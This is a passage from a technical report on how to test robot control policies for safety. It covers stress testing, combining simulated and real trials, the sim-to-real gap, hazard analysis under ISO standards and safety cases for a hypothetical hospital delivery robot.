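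Traffic recordings make this possible for cars, though people may drive differently around a driverless car than they do in the recordings. The developers of a hospital robot would have to make such recordings themselves or guess how often patients step backwards out of a doorway.

### Searching for a failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures without measuring how common they are. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail in simulation. The learning agent controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft, and is rewarded for causing a failure and for using disturbances that are each probable. Lee applied the method to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. A variant looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, so it would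 suit comparing two policies with similar violation counts.

Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, say that the most likely failure gives a bound, because no other failure is more likely. This bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, but ten million others are nearly as likely, the robot fails about one time in 100. The search may also miss the most likely failure, so finding no failures is weak evidence of safety.

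Many of the failures that adaptive stress testing finds aren't useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method tends to find accidents that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) rewards its simulated opponent, a second car on a two-lane highway, for causing collisions while behaving plausibly. The tester's model of the world still determines what counts as plausible or likely. If that model is wrong, the search may focus on failures that hardly ever happen and miss common ones.

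### Combining real and simulated trials

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that real trials take time, equipment, energy and often people to supervise and reset the robot. Researchers therefore run few of them. In the 39 papers for which Abuelsamen found the number of real trials per condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10.

Badithela and colleagues add simulated trials to a small number of real ones. They run the robot in n real situations and reproduce each of those in a simulator, then simulate N more situations. In the simplest version, the estimate of the robot's average real score is

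$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where Y is a real score and f a simulated one. The first term is the average over the extra simulations, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation. If the extra simulations average 0.75, and real scores are on average 0.10 lower than their simulated counterparts, the estimate is 0.65.

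They tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By their account, reaching the same width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more testing effort. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When they tested that policy from only three of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no testing effort.

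The correction has its own uncertainty, so simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores, Y − f, varies less than the real score Y does. When the two scores are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. Running more simulations doesn't remove this limit, because the correction still comes from 60 real trials. Badithela and colleagues tried up to 50,000 simulations, but with their main method the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

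The method is much less useful for rare failures. If neither the robot nor the simulator fails in 60 paired trials, the rate at which the robot fails and the simulator doesn't could still be 5%. The guarantee also requires the real and the extra simulated situations to come from the same population. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the team drew most of its extra objects from a public library and removed unsuitable ones. If the robot's future workplace contains different objects, the interval describes the wrong population.

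### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Testers can also save trials by stopping early, but ordinary confidence bounds don't account for early stopping. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only while a policy still has a chance of passing. Suppose a tester follows their figures, checks after 45, 77 and 105 episodes, and stops at the first pass. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes would then have about an 18% chance of passing the test, although the stated chance of error is 10%.

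Sequential tests keep the chance of error fixed however often the tester looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. Each trial gives both policies a score between 0 and 1, and the evidence X starts at 1 and changes by multiplication:

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)\,X_n.$$

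The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes X, and the method adjusts it using only earlier trials. The tester stops when X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With ξ at 0.5 and a new policy that always scores 0.5 higher, X grows by 25% per trial and passes 20 after 14 trials.

Graded scores reduce the number of trials needed because they distinguish a policy that completes most of a task from one that never moves, even if neither finishes. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, the method needed 1,488 when it scored only success or failure and 598 with partial credit. On five hardware tasks with a budget of 500, it needed 388 with success-or-failure scores and 286 with partial credit. A safety researcher could similarly grade episodes, for example by the robot's smallest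 distance from a person.

The test still needs independent trials under the right conditions, and under the wrong conditions it can quickly pick the wrong policy. It also compares averages, and doesn't establish an upper limit on how often either policy fails. A new policy that keeps slightly further from people in every ordinary episode, but drives into someone once in 10,000 episodes, would probably win within a few dozen trials, long before anyone saw a collision.

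## From simulator to physical robot

Running more episodes in a simulator gives a better estimate of how often a simulated robot breaks the rules, but it doesn't bring that estimate closer to a real robot's rate. The two rates can differ because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the physical system in dynamics, sensing and surroundings. Violations are also harder to count on a physical robot, which has to detect its own, whereas a simulator records every one exactly.

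### Where the benchmark and the machine differ

A robot's dynamics are how it moves in response to its motors, its load and the floor. Safety Gym's Point robot can't tip over because it moves only in a flat plane. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to stop them oscillating too much, which is reasonable for a test environment but doesn't make them more like any particular machine. Real motors also respond late. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and the radius of a hazard circle can be as small as 20 centimetres.

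*Into My Arms* (2026) describes several such differences for a care robot that moves people from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator calculated the torque at each joint with a simple formula, but the real robot's controllers use equations the researchers didn't know, and the torques differed substantially. The researchers had also fixed the simulated wheelchair in place, so some policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped a real one over. They solved this by enlarging the chair's outline in the simulator, and the robot then avoided touching the real chair. A count of tipped wheelchairs in the simulator would have stayed at zero throughout, because the simulated chair couldn't tip.

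Sensing differs even more. A real lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. By default, Safety Gym's software instead calculates the robot's readings from the positions of objects in the arena. Ray and colleagues prefer this method because the readings are better behaved for some objects, but they offer ray tracing as an option. Each set of readings covers one kind of object, so the agent never has to tell a vase from a pillar, and an object hidden behind another still appears. A real lidar could not detect a hazard circle, which has no physical substance. GS and colleagues' test with added sensor noise showed that policies can depend heavily on clean readings.

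The benchmark creates a new layout for every episode, but the layouts used in training and testing come from the same distribution, with the same types of object in the same sort of arena. Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, though their software would allow it. A robot in a hospital corridor may encounter a glass door, a mop bucket or a child, and people also react to the robot by stepping aside or stopping to watch.

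Errors in detecting violations can change a robot's score even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a robot breaks a rule in 25 of 1,000 steps, and its detector catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other steps. The detector would report about 32 violations, and the robot would fail a limit of 25. A detector that missed half of the violations and never raised a false alarm would report 12.5, and the robot would pass easily. Training with the second detector would be worse, because successful algorithms use up most of the violations they are allowed. The agent would settle at about 25 reported violations and 50 real ones.

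### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for differences in dynamics by training it across many simulators with different values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength, in the hope that the real machine will behave like one of them. The method has become standard in robotics because it requires little change to existing training software and the simulators can run in parallel.

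It is less reliable for keeping violations under a limit, because the limit usually applies to the average over all the simulators. A policy could average 5 violations in each of four simulators and 100 in a fifth, and its overall average of 24 would meet a limit of 25. If the real robot resembles the fifth simulator, it will commit four times as many violations as the limit allows.

The method can also fail when every simulator is nearly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single decision, in which the more rewarding of two actions leads to a permanently unsafe state 51% of the time in every simulator but 52% of the time in reality. These figures are one case of a general formula. If the safety limit corresponds to 51%, a policy that chooses this action meets the limit in every simulator but exceeds it in reality. Adding more simulators with the same error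 wouldn't help.

Researchers can look for this weakness without hardware by training in one simulator and testing in another. The benchmark safe-control-gym supports such tests by letting researchers specify constraints and disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, such as mass, according to Ji and colleagues. In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues changed the dynamics between training and testing. In Safety Gym's PointGoal2, for example, they reduced damping by up to 40% and increased mass by up to 5%. Neither ordinary training nor domain randomisation kept safety violations within the limit across the six tasks.

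These tests require few resources and can rule out fragile policies. But they cover only differences that a researcher has thought of and knows how to simulate, so passing them is weaker evidence of robustness than failing them is of fragility.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

As and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost a policy incurs on the real system:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big].$$

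Here π is the policy and ξ is the set of physical parameters that defines one simulator. C is the expected discounted cost, which weights a cost t steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. D is the one-step mismatch, measured as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. The averages are over the simulators and the states s and actions a that the policy encounters in them. L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the expected future cost can change when the robot's state changes by one unit.

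The bound follows from adding up the errors at each step. If the simulator misplaces the robot by a distance D in one step, the expected future cost changes by at most L times D. The same can happen at every later step, and the discount weights add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ).

With γ at 0.99, L at 1 and an average mismatch of 0.01, the extra term is 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. A robot that breaks a rule at every step has a discounted cost of 100, so one that breaks it in 2.5% of steps, as a limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps allows, has a discounted cost of about 2.5. Adding 0.99 raises this to 3.49, so a policy with 25 violations per 1,000 steps in the simulator could have as many as 35 on the physical robot.

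A constant of 1 is optimistic for a robot that moves among obstacles. Suppose the robot misses a hazard circle from one starting point, but spends the next 20 steps inside it if it starts 10 centimetres further to one side. Those steps have a discounted cost of about 18, so L is at least 180 per metre. A mismatch of 1 millimetre per step would then add about 18 to the bound, seven times the 2.5 that the limit allows. For a robot like this, the bound helps explain why small errors matter, but it is too loose to certify anything. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because the real cost equals the bound in the single-decision example.

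The proof assumes that the mismatch is finite and that L exists. An indicator cost has no such L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a forbidden zone. The proof also assumes that the simulated and real systems have the same states, actions, starting conditions and cost function. The bound therefore covers errors in dynamics but not faulty sensors, unfamiliar surroundings or undetected violations.

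### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Nobody can calculate the true mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR, the training method that As and colleagues built on the bound, estimates it from how much simulators disagree:

1. At each training step, the software takes the robot's current state and action and predicts the next state in several simulators with different physical parameters.
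2. It calculates the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a joint angle, and adds the variances together.
3. It multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost for that step.
4. An ordinary constrained algorithm then trains on the increased cost.

The agent learns to avoid situations that are hard to predict. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the simulators' predictions diverge most when the pole is almost upright, because tiny differences determine which way it falls.

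Simulators' predictions can also agree and all be wrong. If none of the simulators includes tyre slip, their predictions may match closely in a fast turn where a real car would skid. The theory deals with this by assuming that the real system is close to the mixture of simulators and that λ is large enough, but the researcher can't verify either assumption in simulation. SPiDR did cope with this kind of omission in one simulated test, where As and colleagues trained a car in a simulator without tyre forces and tested it in one that included them. Of the four methods they compared, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

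### A race car and a walking robot

They then took policies trained entirely in simulation and tested them on two physical robots: a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized robot with four legs.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal without hitting three obstacles | Follow commands to walk and turn |
| Cost at each step | The car's kinetic energy if it is inside an obstacle's circle, plus 1 if it is outside the arena | 1 if any joint is in the outermost quarter of its range |
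| Main measurement | Motion-capture cameras | Joint position sensors |
| Real trials | 5 | 10 |

For both robots, domain randomisation met the limit in the simulator but greatly exceeded it on the physical robot, while SPiDR stayed within it in both settings. As and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of their original training algorithm. They ran too few trials to show that violations are rare, but the test concerned average cost, and the difference between the methods was large.

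SPiDR achieved this without sacrificing performance on the task. On the race car, it outperformed domain randomisation, because the policies trained with domain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when they moved from the simulator to the robot. A third method, RAMU, trained in only one simulated environment. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in just 12% of trials and fell over in the rest. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of domain randomisation was the main reason, so randomisation may still be essential for getting a robot to walk even though it doesn't keep costs within a limit.

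Simpler remedies didn't work as well. When the range of throttle settings in training was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the car still exceeded the limit in a more realistic simulator. Training with a stricter limit of 7.5 or zero brought the real car closer to the original limit but not within it, and with a limit of zero, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. A stricter limit also encourages caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

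One important qualification to the hardware results is how the researchers chose λ. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost approaches the limit, so the final balance between safety and performance uses real data, although the policies never trained on any. The first deployment can be safe if the starting value is large enough, but choosing that value requires prior knowledge of how accurate the simulator is.

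The experiments also mostly tested the gap in dynamics. Cameras tracked the car's position and the obstacles never moved, so the car did not have to detect the obstacles with its own sensors. As and colleagues chose joint position for the Go1 because the robot can measure it accurately. These were sensible choices for testing a theory about dynamics, but a robot that has to recognise a person and judge whether it touched them faces problems that neither experiment included.

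Two earlier studies, by Joonho Lee and colleagues in 2023 and Yunho Kim and colleagues in 2024, also combined constraints with domain randomisation for legged robots. According to As and colleagues, both used constraints mainly to shape the robots' gait and checked in simulation whether the robots met them. If a physical robot walks well after such training, its gait has transferred to hardware, but researchers still have to measure its constraint costs on the robot to know whether they stayed within their limits.

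### Collision rates in a matching arena

A few newer studies report simulated and real results together. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a constraint on its worst episodes, then ran 500 trials on a wheeled robot in a laboratory arranged like the simulated arena.

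| Measure | Simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Moments judged safe by a computer check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The robot collided in about 40 of the 500 real trials, nearly five times the simulated rate. That ratio is rough, because the simulated rate varied by about 5 percentage points between training runs. The researchers also simulated a TurtleBot3 but ran the real trials on a Clearpath Jackal, so some of the increase may come from the change of robot. They attribute the drop in success to the difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and motor delays.

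The computer check calculates the range of actions the policy might choose if its observations were slightly wrong, then tests nine of those actions for collisions over the next moment. He and colleagues take the stable score as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins on the real robot. But the check predicts the robot's movement with an idealised model, so it could overlook a delay in the motors. A share of steps is also a poor guide to collisions. In an episode of 300 steps, 0.8% is only two or three, and one bad step can be enough for a crash.

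### Simulated violations against real ones

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with a real robot arm in more detail. They tested three vision-language-action models, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, which had learned by imitating safe demonstrations instead of by constrained reinforcement learning. The two tasks were to take an object from a crowded table and to open a drawer, in both cases without knocking anything over or dropping it. Each model made 30 attempts per setting in the simulator and 30 on the real arm. In the changed scenes, the target object had a different colour or the objects were in different places. The table gives the number of attempts with a violation, first in the simulator and then on the real arm.

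| Setting | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, original scene | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Crowded table, changed scene | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, original scene | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, changed scene | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

In total, the simulator recorded violations in 46 of 360 attempts, and the researchers recorded them in 123 of 360 attempts on the real arm. The correlation between simulated and real violation rates across the twelve combinations was 0.09, so the simulated rate was almost no help in predicting the real one.

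The changed scenes on the crowded table are the most worrying case, with no violations in 90 simulated attempts but 53 (59%) in 90 real ones. A larger simulated test wouldn't have revealed the problem. In the full benchmark, four fine-tuned models touched an object in 2,994 attempts at this kind of task, across 55 different tables, without a violation. If those attempts were independent, they would imply a simulated violation rate below about 0.1%.

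Some of the difference may come from how the researchers detected violations. In simulation, a program checked exact object positions and contacts against formal rules, but a human operator judged the real attempts. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and there was one physical scene per task. Peng and colleagues therefore call this an initial study and don't present it as a calibrated prediction of real safety.

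### Whether the ranking of methods survives

A simulator with inaccurate violation rates could still rank algorithms correctly, as long as its errors affect every policy similarly. Someone choosing between two algorithms needs only that ranking, so this is the best defence of using benchmark scores for practical decisions.

The defence is weaker when policies exploit different features of the simulator. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the shortest route to the goal passes through a state from which the real robot can't recover. The policy that takes this route is the best possible in simulation but fails completely in reality. A slower policy that avoids that state would rank below it in simulation but above it on the real robot.

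Peng and colleagues' results from the robot arm support the defence for safe successes, which are attempts that complete the task without a violation, but undermine it for violations. The simulated and real rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88, and the three models had the same order in all four settings. For violations, only two of six clear differences between models in simulation went the same way on the real arm. With the drawer in changed scenes, the order was completely reversed. GR00T N1.6 had the most violations in simulation and the fewest in reality, but it completed the real task in only 3 of 30 attempts, so its low count may mostly reflect how little it achieved.

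Even the agreement on safe success is limited evidence. π0.5 came first, π0 second and GR00T N1.6 third in all four settings, simulated and real. The settings therefore mostly confirm a single ordering of three models, and two random orderings would match one time in six. In one simulated comparison, two models were also separated by only one safe success, 24 against 23.

In As and colleagues' hardware tests, domain randomisation and SPiDR both met the safety limit in simulation, but only SPiDR met it on the robots. A simulated benchmark that ranks policies by whether they comply would have rated the two equally safe. Ordinary training makes this kind of failure on hardware likely, because it leaves the policy just under the limit in simulation, with no room for error on the real machine.

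None of these studies tests whether the ranking of algorithms on Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium carries over to hardware, and Ji and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer well to complex applications. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could mark hazard circles on a laboratory floor with tape, track a small wheeled robot with cameras, and run policies from five or six algorithms in matching simulated and real layouts. Because the hazards would only be tape, the robot would do no damage by driving into them. If the simulated and real rankings agreed over many layouts and several training runs per algorithm, researchers would have a much better reason to trust the benchmark's ranking for that kind of robot.

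### What simulation does well

Simulated collisions injure nobody, and that alone justifies doing most early testing in simulation. RAMU's falls happened on a real robot, and each could have broken something. Researchers can also simulate a robot hitting a thousand people to find out which approach speeds cause injuries, a test they would never deliberately run with a real robot.

Simulation is also fast. Using PPO on one graphics card, As and colleagues ran 200 million training steps in under an hour. At the Point robot's 0.02 seconds per step, that many steps would take 46 days of continuous driving.

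A simulator can also repeat a test from exactly the same starting point. Peng and colleagues saved each scene's starting state so that every model started from the same one, then changed one factor at a time, such as an object's colour or position. On a real table, nobody can put twenty dishes back in exactly the same places, so it is harder to tell whether a new policy is better or was just tested on an easier scene.

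Simulated tests can reveal kinds of failure even when their failure rates are inaccurate. GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked over an object before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. An engineer who saw this in the simulator could fix it before any hardware test, without knowing how often it would happen on the real arm. The crowded table produced no violations in simulation, so the engineer would have had to test the real arm to discover the problem there.

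## What a full safety claim has to state

A full safety claim has to name a hazard, people's exposure to it, the severity of the harm, the operating conditions, the confidence level and the evidence. Engineers who build robots and vehicles settle most of these before they run any tests. They use simulators too, but they choose their tests only after working out how the machine could hurt someone. A researcher who uses a benchmark starts with an existing test and has to work out afterwards what the score means.

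### Hazards in a hospital corridor

A hypothetical robot weighs 60 kilograms and carries medicines from a pharmacy to four wards. It travels at up to 0.8 metres per second and shares the corridors with staff, visitors and patients, some of whom use walking frames. Engineers assess machinery risks using ISO 12100, a 2010 standard that Lundteigen covers in a university chapter on machinery safety. They describe the machine, its users and its surroundings, list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce the risks that are too high.

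A team lists hazards by walking the route, talking to staff and reading accident reports. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize* describes an accident that belongs on the list. According to a police report, a delivery robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked over an employee, injuring her, then reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. Designers who think mainly about what is in front of the robot could miss people behind it and people lying on the ground.

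Guide words help a team find hazards that nobody has reported yet. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapts five of them for robots: omission, commission, early, late and value. The team applies each word to everything the robot is supposed to do. For "stop when a person is near", the team asks what happens if the robot doesn't stop, stops for no reason, stops too early, stops too late, or brakes with the wrong force.

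The team then rates each hazard. This table uses the three questions from ISO 13849 and the resulting performance levels, which set how reliable the protective function has to be.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Can people avoid the harm? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks over a patient with a walking frame | Serious | Often | Rarely | PL e |
| Reverses into someone behind it | Serious | Seldom | Rarely | PL d |
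| Rolls against a nurse's foot | Slight | Often | Usually | PL b |
| Stops in a doorway and blocks a resuscitation team | Serious | Seldom | Rarely | PL d |

Engineers used to decide mostly by opinion whether a hazard was avoidable. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has them grade five factors A, B or C, including how fast the hazardous situation develops, and use the combination of grades to determine avoidability.

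The severity of a collision depends on who gets hit. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports crash tests in which a 60-kilogram service robot hit a child-sized dummy in the chest, and a 133-kilogram mobility device hit the child dummy's chest, head and legs and an adult dummy's lower legs. On a hospital ward, a push that a nurse would barely notice could make an elderly patient fall and break a hip. The fall may well do more damage than the blow, and contact force limits don't account for falls.

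### From hazards to requirements and tests

A requirement turns a hazard into something the robot must do. For the patient with the walking frame, the robot has to see people early enough to stop. If it moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a rate a, while a person walks towards it at speed w, it needs a clear view of at least

$$S = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right).$$

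The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last is how far the person walks while it is stopping. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1 metre per second squared and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot at 0.8 metres per second needs to see 2.2 metres ahead. At 0.3 metres per second, it needs only 1 metre. The team can therefore require the robot to slow to 0.3 metres per second wherever a corner or an open door limits its view to less than 2.2 metres, and to stop and wait if it can see less than 1 metre.

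| Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks over a patient | Match speed to the visible distance | Roll a dummy with a walking frame out of doorways at 1.6 m/s |
| Reverses into someone | Reverse only if sensors cover the whole path, down to the floor | Place dummies behind it, standing, crouching and lying down |
| Blocks a resuscitation team | Clear any doorway within 5 seconds of an alarm | Sound the alarm while the robot is in each doorway, with and without a trolley in its way |

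A requirement without a number is hard to test. Stefanakos and colleagues require their robot to respond to an operator's command in under a second and hold a patient's posture to within 5 millimetres. A tester can check both with a stopwatch and a ruler. The researchers also require "gentle, smooth movement", which two testers could judge differently.

Teams number hazards and requirements so that a reader can trace each one back to its reason. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) does this for a robot that helps patients stand up. It rates a fall caused by the robot unbalancing the patient as severe, and links that hazard to a recommendation to calculate worst-case power consumption in advance and display the remaining battery time. A robot that loses power while a patient is leaning on it could drop them, but a list of forbidden contacts would probably not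 include a battery display.

### Unsafe commands from working parts

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst draws the system as a set of loops, as *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) does for surgical robots. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process, such as a robot arm, and receives feedback, such as joint positions. The controller chooses its commands using a model of the process's current state. If that model is wrong, the controller can send a dangerous command even when both it and the arm are working properly.

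The analyst takes each command in turn and looks for situations that would make it unsafe. The corridor robot's "stop" command has at least four:

- The robot doesn't stop for a patient who has fallen, because its software recognises only upright people.
- It stops in a doorway, as designed, when a resuscitation team runs towards it.
- It stops a second too late because the wireless network delayed a nurse's command.
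- It stops for a nurse but moves off again while she still has a hand in the drawer.

The analyst then looks for the causes of each hazard and writes requirements to prevent them. For example, the robot blocks the doorway because it receives no signal from the alarm system, so the requirement is to connect the two. Making the robot drive more cautiously would make this hazard worse.

A cost function built on forbidden contacts would count the first and third of these, and the fourth if the drawer catches her hand, but not the blocked doorway. Driverless cars already cause the same kind of harm on roads. In July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).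 A car can hold up an ambulance without touching anything, so its crash rate per mile can stay low.

Some robots are built to touch people. Stefanakos and colleagues are developing a two-armed machine that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when radiation keeps staff away. A rule against touching people would forbid the task. They found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misreadings of the system's state, even when no component failed. In response, they wrote requirements that depend less on the operator or patient acting at the right moment.

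STPA lists dangerous situations but doesn't estimate their probabilities, so it can't show that a robot meets a target rate. The list also depends on what the analysts can imagine. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a robot arm and a mobile robot, and noted that practical guidance and real examples were still hard to find. They published a list of losses and hazards for mobile robots, which a hospital team could use as a starting point.

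### Operating conditions and scenario coverage

Operating conditions are the places, speeds, people, weather and tasks for which a safety claim is meant to hold. Leaving them out can make a sound result misleading. *Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation* describes tests in a model of a hospital ward with no moving patients or staff, because the robot would patrol at night, when few people are about. That is reasonable for a night patrol, but the results are poor evidence of the robot's safety in the same ward at visiting time.

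For hospitals, a safety claim can describe conditions using the six scales on which *Boosting the hospital by integrating mobile robotic assistance systems* (2024) grades robots: complexity of the surroundings, hygiene, contact with people, contact with objects, flexibility of the workflow, and autonomy. A robot that has been shown to work at one level of a scale needs new evidence before it moves to a harder one.

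Testers then have to cover the conditions they have listed. Six factors, such as lighting, floor surface and crowding, with four settings each make 4,096 combinations, far too many to try on a real robot. About 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. They would catch a fault that appears only on a wet floor in low light, but could easily miss one that appears only when the space is also crowded.

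ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault. It complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the intended function is safe. For a trained policy, that assumption is in doubt. ISO 21448 covers systems that misperceive their surroundings, cope badly with variations in sensor input, or make decisions that people don't expect, and it names machine learning as a case where these problems are relevant. It uses the term "triggering conditions" for the circumstances that set off such a hazard. For the corridor robot, one might be a trolley with a wide tray on thin legs. A laser scanner near the floor can work perfectly, detect only the legs, and let the robot drive into the tray.

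ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test the known hazardous ones directly. For the unknown ones they need long trials in realistic conditions, and some way of judging how much they still haven't seen. One option is the Good–Turing estimate from statistics:

$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total encounters}}.$$

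If the robot has had 2,000 encounters and 12 kinds have occurred only once, about 0.6% of future encounters will be of a kind nobody has recorded. This estimate depends on how finely the team sorts encounters into kinds, and it assumes that next month will resemble this one. Most new kinds will be harmless. Still, if the figure falls, the team has some evidence that its list is getting close to complete. A benchmark that generates every layout with one fixed procedure can't provide that evidence about a real corridor.

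### The safety case

A safety case connects all this evidence to a conclusion. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The top claim for the corridor robot might be that it is acceptably safe on four named wards. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the robot detects people in time, can brake in the distance available, and clears doorways during an alarm. Each rests on test results or on further claims.

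Writing out the argument exposes gaps that a table of results can hide. For example, brake tests on a dry floor support the claim about braking only if the corridor is always dry. If the floor is sometimes wet, the team must find evidence that the robot recognises wet floors, keep the robot away during cleaning, or narrow the overall safety claim.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), lists what a safety case for a vehicle without human supervision should cover. Its scope includes infrastructure, maintenance and support services as well as the vehicle. For a hospital robot, the equivalents would be lifts, the wireless network and the people who clean the sensors. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and expects designers to add items to its lists of prompts.

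The standards differ in what they cover, and several are changing.

| Standard | Subject | Edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related machine controls | 2023 | – |
| ISO 10218-2 | Industrial robot installations | 2025 | – |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 | Final draft |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without faults in road vehicles | 2022 | Working draft, July 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | 2023 (third) | – |

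ISO 13482 is the closest fit for the corridor robot. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is in its approval phase. ISO 10218-2 is meant for industrial settings. A 2026 working draft of shared rules, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, so a hospital corridor, where the public can come and go freely, doesn't qualify. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 were written mainly for vehicles, so a hospital team could borrow their methods but couldn't claim compliance.

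### From simulator to limited release

Engineers collect the evidence in stages and let the robot near people only after it passes the earlier ones. The corridor robot might start in a simulator, move to a laboratory with dummies, then drive on one ward while a person walks beside it with a stop button. After that, a few robots could work on that ward without an escort before the hospital bought more. Each stage needs rules for moving on and for going back. Gao and colleagues note that new network weights need validation before release, so retraining the policy should send the robot back at least one stage.

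Hospital robot projects already work roughly this way. *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* describes a robot that was first tested in set situations, including one in which a person walked slowly ahead of it and refused to give way. It then carried drugs from the pharmacy to a nurses' station in a crowded 2,000-bed hospital in China. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes ten months of work at a health centre in Spain. Staff first worked with prototypes that a person steered remotely, and the robot later patrolled on its own for two months, day and night. Even in that last stage, users found new needs and practical faults.

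Long trials also show how small failure rates build up. Benchmarks reset the scene after every episode, but a real robot starts each job wherever the last one left it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for testing industrial robots over repeated jobs, calculates that a robot that succeeds at 95% of jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time if the jobs are independent. At a 99% success rate, that rises to 82%.

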